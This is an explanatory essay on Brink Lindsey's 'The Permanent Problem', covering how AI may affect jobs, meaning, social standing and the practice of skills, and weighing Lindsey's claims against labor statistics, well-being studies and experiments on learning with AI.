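# Brink Lindsey on AI, work and meaning

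## What is the "permanent problem", and what does Lindsey expect AI to do to jobs?

Brink Lindsey is an American writer on politics and economics and a senior vice president at the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington. He was previously vice president for research at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and his views have changed a fair amount since then. *The Permanent Problem* is the title of his essay series, his podcast and his book, which Oxford University Press published in January 2026.

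Lindsey argues that rich countries have solved the old problem of getting enough food, clothing and shelter, but have not worked out what comes next. Artificial intelligence could force them to. It might take away the jobs that now fill most adults' days, and it lets people use machines for much of what they still do for themselves. How bad that would be depends on what purpose the jobs and the effort served, so Lindsey begins his case with an essay from 1930.

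### What Keynes expected

The British economist John Maynard Keynes published "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" early in the Great Depression. He argued that the slump was an interruption in a much longer run of growth, and that another century of growth would more or less end the struggle for necessities in developed countries. Kabaservice and Lindsey (2026), in *From material abundance to mass flourishing, with Brink Lindsey*, discuss the passage that gave Lindsey's book its name. Keynes wrote that people would then face their "permanent problem", how "to live wisely and agreeably and well". Untold generations had learned to compete and accumulate because they had to, and he thought that unlearning those habits might bring on something like a "general nervous breakdown".

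Keynes was right about growth. Lindsey thinks he was also right about the breakdown, and sees the gloom in today's rich democracies as an example of it. In *Reading Brink Lindsey’s The Permanent Problem*, the economist Michael Rushton (2026) identifies three big predictions in the essay and credits Keynes with getting two right. The one that plainly failed was that people would by now be working about 15 hours a week. In an interview with Marian Tupy for Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of rising living standards, Lindsey jokes that the number looks better if one subtracts the time people spend online at work, but he does not defend the prediction.

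Keynes wrongly assumed that people would take much of their new wealth as free time, which would let them work out how to live. Instead, most adults have to work 40-hour weeks for most of their adult lives to keep their share of that wealth. Lindsey points out that many of them are one stroke of bad luck away from losing their job or car and ending up in serious trouble. A threat to their jobs therefore also threatens their share of the wealth.

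Lindsey does not much like the future Keynes predicted, either. He considers it an Oxbridge don's idea of the good life, in which people don't toil or think about tomorrow. He wants a society that keeps expanding knowledge, with room for people who would rather do something else.

### Plenty without flourishing

Lindsey's diagnosis depends on two terms, mass plenty and mass flourishing. Mass plenty is the condition in which nearly everyone has enough food, shelter and clothing, and Lindsey thinks the rich countries have reached it. Mass flourishing would mean that most people flourish. He starts from the word's root meaning, to flower or bloom, and defines flourishing as realizing one's potential by developing and exercising one's inborn capacities. People do this through relationships, projects and experiences, in whatever mixture suits them, so a person can flourish with absorbing projects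 and few friendships, or the reverse. Flourishing takes effort, and a person can be comfortable, even content, without it.

Lindsey thinks most people lack good conditions for flourishing now. He puts the share who have them at 20 to 30 percent, meaning the highly educated professionals and managers whose jobs offer autonomy, interesting problems, bright colleagues and some social standing. The rest mostly have jobs with little autonomy and a lot of drudgery, sometimes without control over their own schedules. The figure is the rough size of a social class, not a measurement of who flourishes, so it is best read as a claim about who gets the good jobs.

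Lindsey sorts the causes into what he calls a triple crisis of capitalism. The crisis of inclusion is the weakening link between economic growth and good lives for most people, seen in deepening class divisions and fraying families and friendships. The crisis of dynamism is that growth is slowing, as people with a comfortable stake in the status quo find it easier to organize against disruptive change. The crisis of politics is that two rival elites, one in business and one in the professions, dominate public life and leave ordinary people out of it, so government can do little about stagnation or exclusion. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Assessing Brink Lindsey's "The Permanent Problem"*, describes the loss of inclusion more harshly, as an educated meritocracy hardening into a caste.

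AI bears most directly on inclusion because of how Lindsey explains the class divide. In his account, industrialization needed enormous amounts of physical labor and routine clerical work. The work was often dirty and dangerous, but it gave ordinary workers a direct and essential part in a common project. Since then, companies in rich countries have automated much of that work or moved it to poorer countries, and technological progress has become the work of highly trained specialists. Ordinary workers lost leverage and standing along with the jobs.

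The labor economist David Autor (2024) gives an account of the computer age that fits this well. He argues that computers made information easy to get, but information is only an input to decision-making, and the people who make consequential decisions are mostly experts with degrees. Computers therefore concentrated power and resources among those experts, rather than putting everyone on an equal footing as many people had expected. They also automated a broad layer of middle-skill jobs in offices and factories. Autor's history supports Lindsey's picture of a fortunate minority pulling away. It does not establish that everyone else is living badly, and Tupy presses Lindsey on that point.

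Tupy's objection rests on Gallup polling. From 1979 to 2025, roughly 80 percent of Americans said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their own lives, though only about 20 percent now think the country is going in the right direction. If four in five people are satisfied, it is hard to see how seven or eight in ten could be missing out on a good life. Lindsey replies that he gives little weight to such surveys, because psychologically healthy people make the best of whatever circumstances they are in and because culture affects the answers. Latin Americans, for example, report more satisfaction for their level of income than Scandinavians or the Japanese do.

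Lindsey's point about people making the best of things is fair, and it would explain why the line stays flat while incomes rise. His point about culture helps him less, because it is a reason to distrust comparisons between countries, and Tupy's figure follows a single country for 46 years. Rejecting self-reports would also weaken Lindsey's own case, since he begins the same interview with the pessimism that people across the political spectrum express and treats it as a symptom of the trouble.

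Lindsey would rather look at the conditions people live in. Compared with college graduates, Americans without a degree have become less likely to be in the workforce and less likely to marry, their children are much less likely to grow up with two parents, and the gap in life expectancy has widened in recent years. This is better evidence than a satisfaction poll, and it makes a strong case that one part of the country has fallen behind another. But to conclude from these gaps that most people lack the conditions for a good life, one has to accept Lindsey's standard, which compares people today with what their wealth and technology ought to make possible. He concedes to Tupy that people are doing better than ever compared with the past.

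### Horses and the social minimum

Lindsey (2023) set out his view of AI and employment in *What are humans for?* in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. He begins by granting that earlier scares came to little. In the 1950s and 1960s people feared that computers would put the masses out of work. Economists have since blamed the panic on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. Human wants have no obvious limit, so there will always be something useful left to do.

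He then points out a gap in this reassurance: there can be endless work to do, but it can be worth too little to be worth doing. This happened to horses after cars, trucks and tractors arrived. A horse could still pull a carriage as well as before, but its work no longer earned enough to cover its feed and upkeep. So owners stopped using horses for most purposes, and the number of horses fell dramatically.

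For people, the relevant cost is what Lindsey calls the social minimum, the standard of living that a society guarantees whether or not they work. Preindustrial societies had almost no social minimum, but rich societies have one and raise it as they get richer. Lindsey argues that when the value of a person's work drops below this minimum, taking part in the labor market stops making economic sense for them.

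Suppose a warehouse worker could earn $24,000 a year and the social minimum is $18,000, so working leaves this person $6,000 better off. If automation cuts what employers will pay for the same work to $15,000, the job still exists, but the worker would be $3,000 better off without it. Now suppose instead that the country grows richer and raises the minimum to $25,000. The original $24,000 wage would then be $1,000 below the minimum, even without any automation. Either a lower wage or a higher minimum can leave people better off not working, and AI could plausibly cause both by reducing wages for some work and making society as a whole richer.

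In the example, as in Lindsey's argument, a person who takes a job gives up the entire minimum. Governments can design benefits differently. If the program withdrew only 50 cents of support for each dollar earned, the worker on $15,000 would lose $7,500 of the $18,000 and keep $10,500, for a total income of $25,500. That is more than the $18,000 available without working, though each extra dollar of wages would raise the worker's income by only 50 cents. So the wage at which people become unemployable in Lindsey's sense isn't fixed. It depends partly on how legislators write the rules, which also affect whether there is a sharp cutoff at all.

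The comparison with horses is loose in another way. A horse below its threshold was a cost to its owner, who could get rid of it, whereas a person below the threshold has, by definition, an alternative that pays at least as well as the job. That may be a sad outcome for other reasons, but it is very different from what happened to the horses. Customers also rarely cared whether a horse had done the hauling, but they often care whether a person has done the work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers whether even a very mild preference for things made or done by people could keep labor's share of national income high if robots could do everything. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* notes that before industrialization, buyers knew the weaver and the baker, and the maker's skill and reputation were part of the product.

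These arguments seriously weaken the idea that machines will replace human labor as a whole, as they replaced horses. They do less to weaken Lindsey's forecast, which is about people at the bottom of the labor market. Labor could keep a large share of national income because audiences pay a few thousand musicians well, but that wouldn't make warehouse workers any better off.

### Have people already started to leave?

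Lindsey believes that the process is under way. He cites the labor force participation rate, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one, among American men aged 25 to 54. It fell from 97 percent in 1960 to 89 percent in 2023, and he says most of the decline came at the low end of the labor market. In his view, technological unemployment is "what it amounts to", though people do not usually call it that.

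Both numbers match the official Bureau of Labor Statistics series. Lindsey describes a slow but steady slide between them, which fits the first five decades better than the years just before he wrote. The rate reached a low of roughly 88 percent in the mid-2010s and then, apart from the pandemic, edged back up. That increase is hard to explain if automation and a rising floor both keep pushing the rate down, as his theory holds.

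The trend among women fits Lindsey's argument even less well. The participation rate of American women in the same age group rose from a little over 40 percent in 1960 to more than 75 percent in 2023, so attachment to paid work grew in the population as a whole even as it weakened among men. Women had good reasons to enter paid work that were unrelated to automation, and Lindsey could say that their entry hides the effect he has in mind. But a second wage in the household also lets some men stay out of work without relying on the welfare state. An American man without children or a disability can claim very little cash from the government once unemployment insurance runs out, so if he doesn't work, a partner or parent is often supporting him. Lindsey's definition of the floor refers to what "social institutions" provide, which is perhaps loose enough to include families. If so, the floor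 doesn't depend mainly on policy, and it need not rise in step with national wealth.

Participation has dropped only slightly among college-educated men and a great deal among other men, as one would expect if employers wanted less-educated men's work less and their wages fell as a result. That pattern alone doesn't show whether machines or imports were the cause, and Lindsey himself, talking to Kabaservice, mentions work sent to poor countries as well as work lost to automation. Labor economists have also looked at disability benefits, prison records and poor health as explanations. Automation is very probably one of the causes, but Lindsey's phrase attributes the whole eight-point drop to it.

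### The forecast, and how it moved

Lindsey draws a fairly modest prediction from this history. He takes seriously the possibility that AI could eventually leave large numbers of people "functionally unemployable", but allows that it might instead make ordinary workers much more productive. He bets that AI will create all kinds of new jobs but still, on balance, weaken commitment to paid employment, especially at the low end.

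AEI's *The end of work*, which draws on Autor's more recent thinking, offers a rival forecast. It holds that AI can spread expertise as well as replace it, so that nurses take on more diagnosis and paralegals draft complex filings. Early evidence from coding, customer support and professional writing shows that AI tools bring less-experienced workers closer to the level of their experienced colleagues. This is evidence against a simple story of replacement, but it concerns how well people perform in jobs they already hold, and the workers Autor has in mind have solid training. Both forecasts could come true if nurses and paralegals moved up while people with few skills kept leaving the workforce.

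Unemployment figures are a poor test of Lindsey's bet for much the same reason. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work or waiting for recall from a layoff. Someone who decides that no available job is worth taking, and stops looking, is no longer counted. The prediction could therefore be coming true even while unemployment is low. Labor force participation among people without degrees is a better test, and a lasting rise in it would count heavily against him.

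Some writers accept the possibility of large job losses and see no reason for alarm. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to deal with inequality and insecurity, and that more productive technology makes the known solutions easier to carry out. His editor adds that most Americans already have no job, counting children, the old and full-time caregivers. This is a strong answer to the fear of poverty, provided that voters agree to pay for it. In Lindsey's terms, it amounts to setting the social minimum high enough that falling below it does no financial harm. Lindsey worries mostly about what happens to people once they have enough money.

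Rapid progress in AI had little place in the book. Lindsey (2026) explained why in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, his April 2026 introduction to a podcast episode with his son, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He had regarded fast AI as a "cheat code". If the technology improved as quickly as its biggest promoters claimed, many of the changes he described would come much sooner, and he did not want his argument to depend on that. *Back to the future* (Lindsey, 2025), an essay published that December, also sets aside "scare stories" of people outcompeted by machines. It describes people who choose to leave paid work because machines have made them rich enough to do so, a program he calls economic independence.

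In 2026 he gave more weight to the faster scenario. He told Tupy that AI was a "huge wild card" for anyone looking a century ahead, and that progress did not seem to be slowing. On 18 February he published an essay in his newsletter, *The Permanent Problem*, titled "Superhuman AI would bring the permanent problem front and center". By April he was describing AI's accomplishments so far as transformational, and he expected bigger things to come.

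Lindsey's view of who was likely to lose work changed as well. In 2023 he had thought the losses would probably come at the low end. When Tupy suggested that AI might erode white-collar jobs while plumbers and electricians prospered, Lindsey called this entirely possible and said he would welcome higher status for people who fix things. But those white-collar workers are largely the 20 to 30 percent for whom, by his account, the present system works. Reaching them first would be an odd way for AI to end a crisis of inclusion, because it would narrow the class gap by making the good jobs worse.

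He has not given dates for any of this. At the end of the April episode, he asked his son about AI that could match or beat the best people at anything done on a computer. Jack Lindsey said he now expected things to happen faster than he did when he started in the field. He found it hard to imagine people working the same way in ten years, though the time new technology takes to spread might slow the change. His father welcomed the vague answer and said that anyone who offers definite timelines is "full of it".

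In the same episode's opening remarks, he had separated two unknowns, how capable AI will become and how far it will have spread through the economy, a distinction he took from the blogger Matthew Yglesias. If businesses are slow to adopt very capable systems, the result could be close to what he bet on in 2023, a long decline in which people at the margin stop looking for work a few at a time. If businesses adopt them quickly, professionals could lose their jobs mid-career, with mortgages to pay and no savings plan for it.

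## What does work give people, and could they get it without a job?

Professionals who lost their jobs to AI would lose their salaries and, Lindsey thinks, much of what makes their lives good. Talking to Tupy for Human Progress, he calls the work of the fortunate 20 or 30 percent "an arena for flourishing", and he thinks no earlier workplace offered as much. Most other jobs do little more than pay the bills.

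### Challenge and standing

Lindsey uses psychology to explain why hard work can be enjoyable. People get bored when a task is too easy and anxious when it is far too hard. Between those extremes, they can become so absorbed that they stop noticing the time, a state psychologists call flow. Lindsey gives the example of tennis, which isn't much fun without the difficulty a net adds.

This helps explain the line he draws between jobs. A lawyer who improves can take on harder cases, while a warehouse picker who improves can mostly just go faster, at a pace the employer sets. But having a degree doesn't neatly separate the two kinds of job, though Lindsey draws the line roughly there. An electrician tracing a fault in an old house has a puzzle to solve and no one supervising, while plenty of graduates spend their days filling in forms. Tupy had recently paid a man $200 for an hour's work changing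 a ceiling light. Workers like that mainly lack status, since they may already have the challenge, the autonomy and the money.

Lindsey's central claim is that people need challenges, but not necessarily "work for pay". This is plainly right about flow, since people get absorbed in climbing, singing in choirs, fixing old motorcycles and looking after small children without being paid. It is less obvious for something else he values, the pride people take in "keeping a roof over their family's heads" and in being productive members of society. That pride depends partly on whether other people need, or at least respect, what someone does, so a dull job can supply it while an absorbing hobby may not.

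### Children and retirees

Tupy has long opposed a universal basic income, partly because he thinks work gives people structure and a sense of accomplishment as well as money. Arguing against his own view, he suggests that children and retirees do fine without jobs. He says he meets few 80-year-olds who wish they were still working, and most seem happy taking cruises. Surveys support his point about retirees. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing and employment* reports that retired people are more satisfied with their lives than people in jobs, while unemployed people are less satisfied, more anxious and have a weaker sense of purpose.

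Lindsey replies that children are working all the time, since they have to figure out the world and learn to get along with other people. Retirees, he says, have already had a career, and they are proud of the work they did, or at least of having supported a family. He admits that some of them "shrivel and waste away" without the stimulation of the workplace, especially those who had intellectually exciting jobs.

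He is right about children, but adults arrange most of the challenges children face. Teachers set harder work each year, the law requires children to attend school, and everyone tells them they are preparing for adult life. A 35-year-old with an income and no job has no teacher to set challenges. If adult life no longer included a job, parents and teachers would also need another reason for all that preparation.

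His point about retirees causes more trouble for his own position. If they are content because they can look back on a career, then paid work does matter, even decades later. The first people to lose their jobs to AI would have a career to look back on, but someone who is 15 now might never have one. Lindsey could answer that retirees are content because they accomplished something serious, and that raising a family or building up a local club would also count. That would fit his central claim, and a job would then be only the most common way to accomplish something.

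### When the unemployed retire

Matthew Yglesias notes that the well-being of unemployed people jumps when they reach retirement age, even though they still aren't working. DeLong takes up this point in *The Permanent Problem of the Human Race* and concludes that having "a valued social identity" matters more than being rich or even having work to do.

The evidence comes from a long-running German survey of about 20,000 people a year, in which respondents rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) studied respondents who retired at 50 or older between 1984 and 2009 and didn't intend to go back to work. About 2,100 of them had retired from a job, and another 696 had been unemployed for at least two years.

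Average satisfaction barely changed when people with jobs retired, going from 7.17 to 7.16. When the long-term unemployed retired, it rose from 6.12 to 6.47, which closed about a third of the gap between the two groups. By comparison, marriage raises satisfaction by only about 0.2 points on average, as Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb point out in a summary for VoxEU, an economics research site.

Hetschko and colleagues explain the rise by a change in expectations. People expect an able-bodied 58-year-old to have a job, and the 58-year-old expects it too, but nobody expects it of a pensioner. The researchers chose to study retirement because so little else changes at that point, though household income did rise by about 6 percent and people felt slightly healthier. After adjusting for such changes, they found that unemployed men with no earlier long spell out of work gained 0.41 points more than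 similar men who retired from jobs. Comparable women gained almost nothing, but women who had also been unemployed earlier in life gained 0.36 points when they retired.

Many people in the sample probably didn't choose when to retire, because Germans on means-tested benefits had to do so as soon as they qualified for a pension. That makes it less likely that the gain is inflated by people retiring just when they were ready to enjoy it. On a poster about the research, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report an even larger gain among people whose retirement was outside their control. Relief from job hunting is harder to rule out as part of the explanation. The VoxEU summary puts the gain for a typical man at about 0.3 points, and at nearly 0.7 if he had been looking for work. Perhaps the men who most wanted to meet the norm gained most when it no longer applied to them, or perhaps looking for work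 at 60 had made them miserable.

The working paper concludes that failing to meet the norm is "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. It argues that a lack of routine, activity and company can't matter much in the long run, since retirement restores none of them. The poster's claim that the norm explains the harm "at least to some extent" is easier to defend. A man may spend his retired days exactly as he spent his unemployed ones and rate his life more highly only because he has stopped measuring it against a job, so his rating doesn't show whether he is ever absorbed in anything.

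An earlier study by Knabe and three other economists, which Hetschko and colleagues cite, gets a little closer to that. It compared how people felt over the course of a day and found that the long-term unemployed felt about as good on average as people with jobs. They were sadder than employed people when doing similar things, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. These findings suggest that a large part of what people miss in unemployment is standing, which other people can restore without giving them back the job. They don't refute Lindsey's claim that people need challenges.

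Yglesias suggests that Keynes missed the stigma of idleness because, in his world, a gentleman could respectably live on family money. DeLong replies that Keynes had noticed such people and thought most of them had "failed disastrously" at living well. They had an income but, in Keynes's words, "no associations or duties or ties". If Keynes was right, money and social approval aren't enough to live well. His evidence was only his impression of the rich people of his day, but it is a useful warning against treating stigma as the whole problem.

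### A career to look back on

The German data also bear on Lindsey's remark about the rear-view mirror. If retirees' satisfaction depends partly on pride in their careers, ending a career in unemployment should make retirement somewhat less satisfying. Hetschko and colleagues looked at 258 people who still had a job three years before they retired and then lost it. Their satisfaction averaged 6.31 in their last year of work, 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 in the first two years of retirement. When the economists compared the same people over time, they found no lasting harm from the final spell of unemployment. If anything, these people were more satisfied in retirement than they had been at work. That fits Lindsey's low opinion of many jobs, though the last year before losing a job may be unusually bad.

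Although their careers ended badly, many of these people still had long working lives to look back on, because Germans needed at least 15 years of pension insurance to draw an early pension on grounds of unemployment.

Clark and Lepinteur (2024), in *I Can’t Forget about U*, studied entire working lives and did find a lasting effect of unemployment. They used the life histories of nearly 48,000 retirees over 65 in 29 European countries, who also answered 12 questions about their quality of life, such as how often they look forward to each day. Total scores could range from 12 to 48. Retirees who had ever been unemployed for six months or more scored about one point lower, or 0.16 of a standard deviation. Adjusting for current income, health and family situation reduced this only to 0.14, about the same as the difference associated with having no partner at home. So most of the effect seems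 to be psychological.

People who are prone to gloom might also be more likely to lose their jobs, which would produce the same pattern. To deal with this, Clark and Lepinteur used the unemployment rate among a person's peers, people of the same sex and education born in the same country at about the same time. That rate rises when the economy is weak, whatever the individual's temperament. Unemployment still lowered well-being in retirement.

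The timing of unemployment helps reconcile the two studies. The German one found no harm from unemployment just before retirement, and Clark and Lepinteur found that unemployment between the ages of 30 and 50 did more damage than unemployment later. People's working lives do seem to affect them in old age, as Lindsey says, but the effect is modest. The average score was 37, and a retiree who scores 36 is still doing fairly well.

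Neither study covers the people who matter most for Lindsey's argument, those who never have a career. Clark and Lepinteur included only people who had spent at least a year in the labor market. Lifelong homemakers are an imperfect comparison because they had a recognized role and people who depended on them, and a young adult whom no employer needs would have neither.

Such a person might suffer less if many others were in the same position. Clark found in earlier research that the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people in Britain narrows where regional unemployment is higher, and other economists have found similar patterns in Australia, South Africa and Germany. Stutzer and Lalive found that being unemployed did less harm in parts of Switzerland with a weaker work ethic, which they measured by residents' support for a cut in unemployment benefits. Hetschko and colleagues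 cite all of this as evidence that norms matter. So if AI made joblessness common, the shame might fade. But even in a region with high unemployment, most people who want a job have one, so these studies are weak evidence about a country where most people don't.

Shame could also fade without anything taking its place. DeLong thinks a rich society will have to create new stages of life, besides retirement, schooling and raising children, that give people a purpose of their own and the respect of others. This may be harder than having people retire younger. Yglesias notes that nobody minds if an affluent person in their sixties plays golf all day. People would mind more if the person were 35, probably because they think of retirement as something earned.

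### Losing rank and losing purpose

Lindsey compares what AI could do to knowledge workers, if it reaches them first, to what the past 20 years have done to journalists. Clark and Lepinteur's results suggest that knowledge workers would take this badly, because past unemployment had a larger lasting effect on better-educated retirees, who had presumably expected more from their working lives.

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) describes clever, hard-working people in law, finance and consulting who went to the right schools and followed the rules. He supposes that two-thirds of them could be "toast" within 20 or 25 years, as people obsessed with AI outcompete them. Cowen jokes that the American ones will end up as middle managers at energy companies in Houston, earning $300,000 a year where they might have made $1.5 million,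 and that they would regard this as a horrible outcome.

Such a person has mainly lost rank. The problems in Houston may be just as absorbing, and many people would be delighted to have the job. Some professionals who fear that AI will make life purposeless may really be afraid of mattering less. Cowen suspects this of himself. He expects the world to need fewer public intellectuals and isn't thrilled about it, but he wonders whether his objection is just a "greedy, selfish little intuition". He guesses that 85 percent of people would quite like a world in which looks, charm and conversation counted for more and book learning for less.

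Wounded vanity explains only part of it, though. A translator with 30 years in the trade belongs to a tradition with its own standards and heroes. If machines ended that tradition, gardening wouldn't replace it, however satisfying. Weavers and miners lost something similar, but unlike them, many of today's professionals raise money for political parties, advise governments or hold office. Cowen can imagine many political movements forming to slow AI down. He doubts they would succeed, because companies could have the work done in other countries.

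### Too much meaning

Cowen predicts a "surfeit" of meaning, because people will have to rebuild nearly every institution around AI, from think tanks and film studios to governments, and nobody can be sure of doing it well. He expects this to take less time than the 40 years he says Americans needed to make the best use of electricity, but he thinks people who talk of a year or two are very wrong. He also doesn't expect mass unemployment.

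For now, AI makes Cowen work harder because it makes effort more rewarding. He thinks an 18-year-old who put off learning to use it until 23 would be five years behind. He expects AI to bring more leisure eventually, but mostly as a long retirement after years of intense work. Part of the leisure that Keynes predicted has already arrived as extra years of retirement. If Cowen is right, having no career to look back on is a problem for the fairly distant future, since almost everyone will have a hectic career first.

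Cowen, however, often seems to use "meaning" for drama, with high stakes and constant change. He says it will be exhausting. Lindsey would call that too much challenge, which he considers as bad for people as too little. Cowen's evidence also comes largely from people who love AI, including himself, the DeepMind staff in his audience and a 15-year-old with terrible grades who is building a company around AI agents. They may be poor guides to how a laid-off claims adjuster would feel.

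The jobs Lindsey predicts vary in how engaging they would be. Some people would travel abroad to help Kenyans or Peruvians adopt AI on their own terms, which almost anyone could find absorbing. Far more would gather and label data for AI systems, or serve as subjects in experiments on new drugs and devices. Data labeling could easily become drudgery, and a trial subject has to do little more than turn up. Still, someone who did either job for 30 years could be proud of having supported a family.

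## Why does he fear that AI would leave people rich but diminished?

A job also keeps people in practice. A bookkeeper who would never do sums for pleasure does them every weekday and stays good at them. Lindsey worries that AI will let people stop practicing almost everything at work, at school and at home. This could happen even if nobody lost a job.

### Make or buy

In "What are humans for?", Lindsey applies the make-or-buy decision that every manufacturer faces to everything people might hand over to machines. A furniture company, for example, can make its own hinges or buy them. Buying is often cheaper this year, but making them may teach the company something it can profit from later.

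Handing over a task saves time and effort now, but it also ends the practice that builds or maintains an ability. Unused abilities decay, and Lindsey thinks specialization has already shown this, since people get very good at one thing and lose much of the rest. Living well takes ability, because people have to slowly develop the capacity "to accomplish and enjoy" much of what matters. So people who always choose convenience could end up with plenty of free time but able to do little with it.

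Suppose a student has a week to write 1,500 words on why the Roman Republic collapsed. A chatbot could produce a decent essay in a minute, perhaps a better one than the student's. But nobody needs another student essay on the Roman Republic. The teacher assigned it to develop skills the student won't practice if a chatbot writes it, such as reading three historians who disagree, deciding which to believe, and noticing that the fourth paragraph contradicts the second.

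The student saves several hours, and spending them on rehearsals for a play might be a good trade. But a student who makes the same trade on every assignment for four years will graduate without the skill and have trouble telling when a chatbot's argument is bad. A manager who has AI draft a routine letter is in a different position, because she already knows how to write and just wants the letter.

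The comparison with firms gets weaker as AI gets better. A company keeps an ability in-house because it expects to profit from it or doesn't trust its suppliers. If a machine could always write better and more cheaply than any person, a sensible company would close its writing department. Lindsey then needs a different premise, that being able to think and write is part of a good life whether or not anyone needs the results. He believes this, but the comparison with firms doesn't support it.

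Lindsey also gives no rule for deciding which abilities people should keep. Not every lost ability matters, since few people regret that they can't shoe a horse. But he often returns to health, attention, reading and close relationships, which most other activities depend on.

### The older machines

Lindsey thinks people were getting these decisions wrong long before ChatGPT. He draws here on an essay in *The Economist* by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. A popular internet joke compares language models to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Shoggoths were made as servants and rebelled against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi reply that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, because markets and bureaucracies are also vast, impersonal systems that process information. A price, for example, condenses what millions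 of buyers and sellers know into one number.

These systems made people rich, but Lindsey thinks they also took over tasks that held families and neighbors together. In the Human Progress interview, he points out that in poor farming societies a spouse was also a business partner. Children helped on the farm and later looked after their parents, while neighbors helped one another through hard times and provided most of the entertainment. People in rich countries now buy much of this help or get it from the state. Lindsey is glad that they can choose their own communities. But when friends and relatives do few practical jobs for one another, seeing them becomes just one way to spend an evening, and companies are very good at marketing the alternatives.

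Tupy puts more of the blame on the welfare state and would start by abolishing it. Lindsey answers that no country has run a complex modern economy without one, and that taking benefits away would make many people poorer in order to force them to rely on each other. He thinks markets handle child care especially badly. It takes a lot of labor from people parents trust, so either parents pay a great deal or day cares pay staff poorly and children get worse care.

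The time parents spend on their children is also a problem for his account. By the Pew Research Center's count, American fathers spent about 2.5 hours a week on child care in 1965 and about 8 in 2016. Mothers went from about 10 hours to 14, even though far more of them had jobs. Washing machines and ready meals seem to have freed up time for what matters, as their makers promised. Lindsey might say that parents spend too much of the extra time hovering over their children, which he dislikes, but that is a different complaint from saying that they neglect them.

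### Do unused abilities decay?

Lindsey's main evidence of decay concerns reading. In two essays from 2025, he argues that Americans are losing cognitive ability, citing tests of adults and schoolchildren and the reversal of the Flynn effect, the rise in raw IQ scores during the 20th century. In his account, books were both the best mental exercise and the most entertaining pastime until television arrived. He says the growth of college education counteracted television's effect for a few decades, but phones and social media have since outweighed that benefit.

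Reading scores have fallen. In the OECD's survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. In 2024, American 12th-graders had the lowest average reading score since the current national test began in 1992.

The IQ evidence is more mixed. *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) used Norwegian conscription records and found the decline even among brothers, with the younger ones scoring lower. This supports Lindsey's view that the cause is cultural rather than genetic. *Looking for Flynn Effects in a Recent Online U.S. Adult Sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) examined the scores of nearly 400,000 American adults from 2006 to 2018. Scores for verbal reasoning and for number and letter series fell, but scores for mentally rotating shapes rose.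 Perhaps people improved at the skills they practiced and got worse at the rest. That would fit Lindsey's theory, though it would be far from a general decline in intelligence.

Most of this happened before chatbots were common, so it is weak evidence about AI's effects. Lindsey told Tupy that one of the first things students used AI for was outsourcing their thinking and learning, with potentially disastrous results. Several experiments are relevant to this concern.

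For *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2025), Fan, Tang and colleagues had 117 university students write and then revise an essay. Some had help from ChatGPT, and others had a human expert, a set of writing tools or no extra help. The ChatGPT group's essays improved most, but those students learned no more about the subject than the others. Judging by this result, the student with the Roman essay would get a better grade and be no worse off.

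In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students to practice mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints but held back the answers, or only books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version raised them by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had worked from books, and they didn't realize they had learned less. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the book group.

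Adults can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, while those without one averaged 67 percent. But participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who mostly had it write the code.

A well-designed AI tutor can improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The experiment covered only two lessons, and Harvard students are unusually good at making themselves study.

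These experiments all concern people learning something new, but Lindsey also fears that people will lose abilities they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Experienced doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI to spot precancerous growths in some of their patients. In the months before, they found growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study wasn't randomized, and the doctors' workload also rose, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

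Lindsey's claim holds up fairly well for people who let AI do the hard part. It doesn't hold for AI in general, and he doesn't really say it does, since he would like children to have AI tutors that help them learn. But in the Turkish study the researchers decided which students got the tutoring version, while a 16-year-old at home can choose the version that gives the answers.

### WALL-E and Brave New World

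Lindsey uses two stories to show where bad choices could lead. In the 2008 film *WALL-E*, machines do everything for the passengers of a giant spaceship, who drift in hover chairs, drink their meals and have become obese. Lindsey told Human Progress that this was "a complete waste of the human potential". In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a world government keeps people docile with entertainment, casual sex and a drug called soma. Lindsey thinks the novel fits the present much better than George Orwell's *1984* does, because he believes easy pleasures now degrade people more than fear does.

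*WALL-E* is closer than *Brave New World* to what Lindsey's make-or-buy argument predicts. Huxley's rulers breed and condition people to want the lives they get, and one of them argues that human beings can't cope with freedom. In *WALL-E*, people mostly seem to have drifted into helplessness by accepting one pleasant comfort after another. The film is also more hopeful. The ship's captain becomes curious about Earth, stays up asking the computer about it and decides to go back. Lindsey likewise has faith that people want to explore and figure things out.

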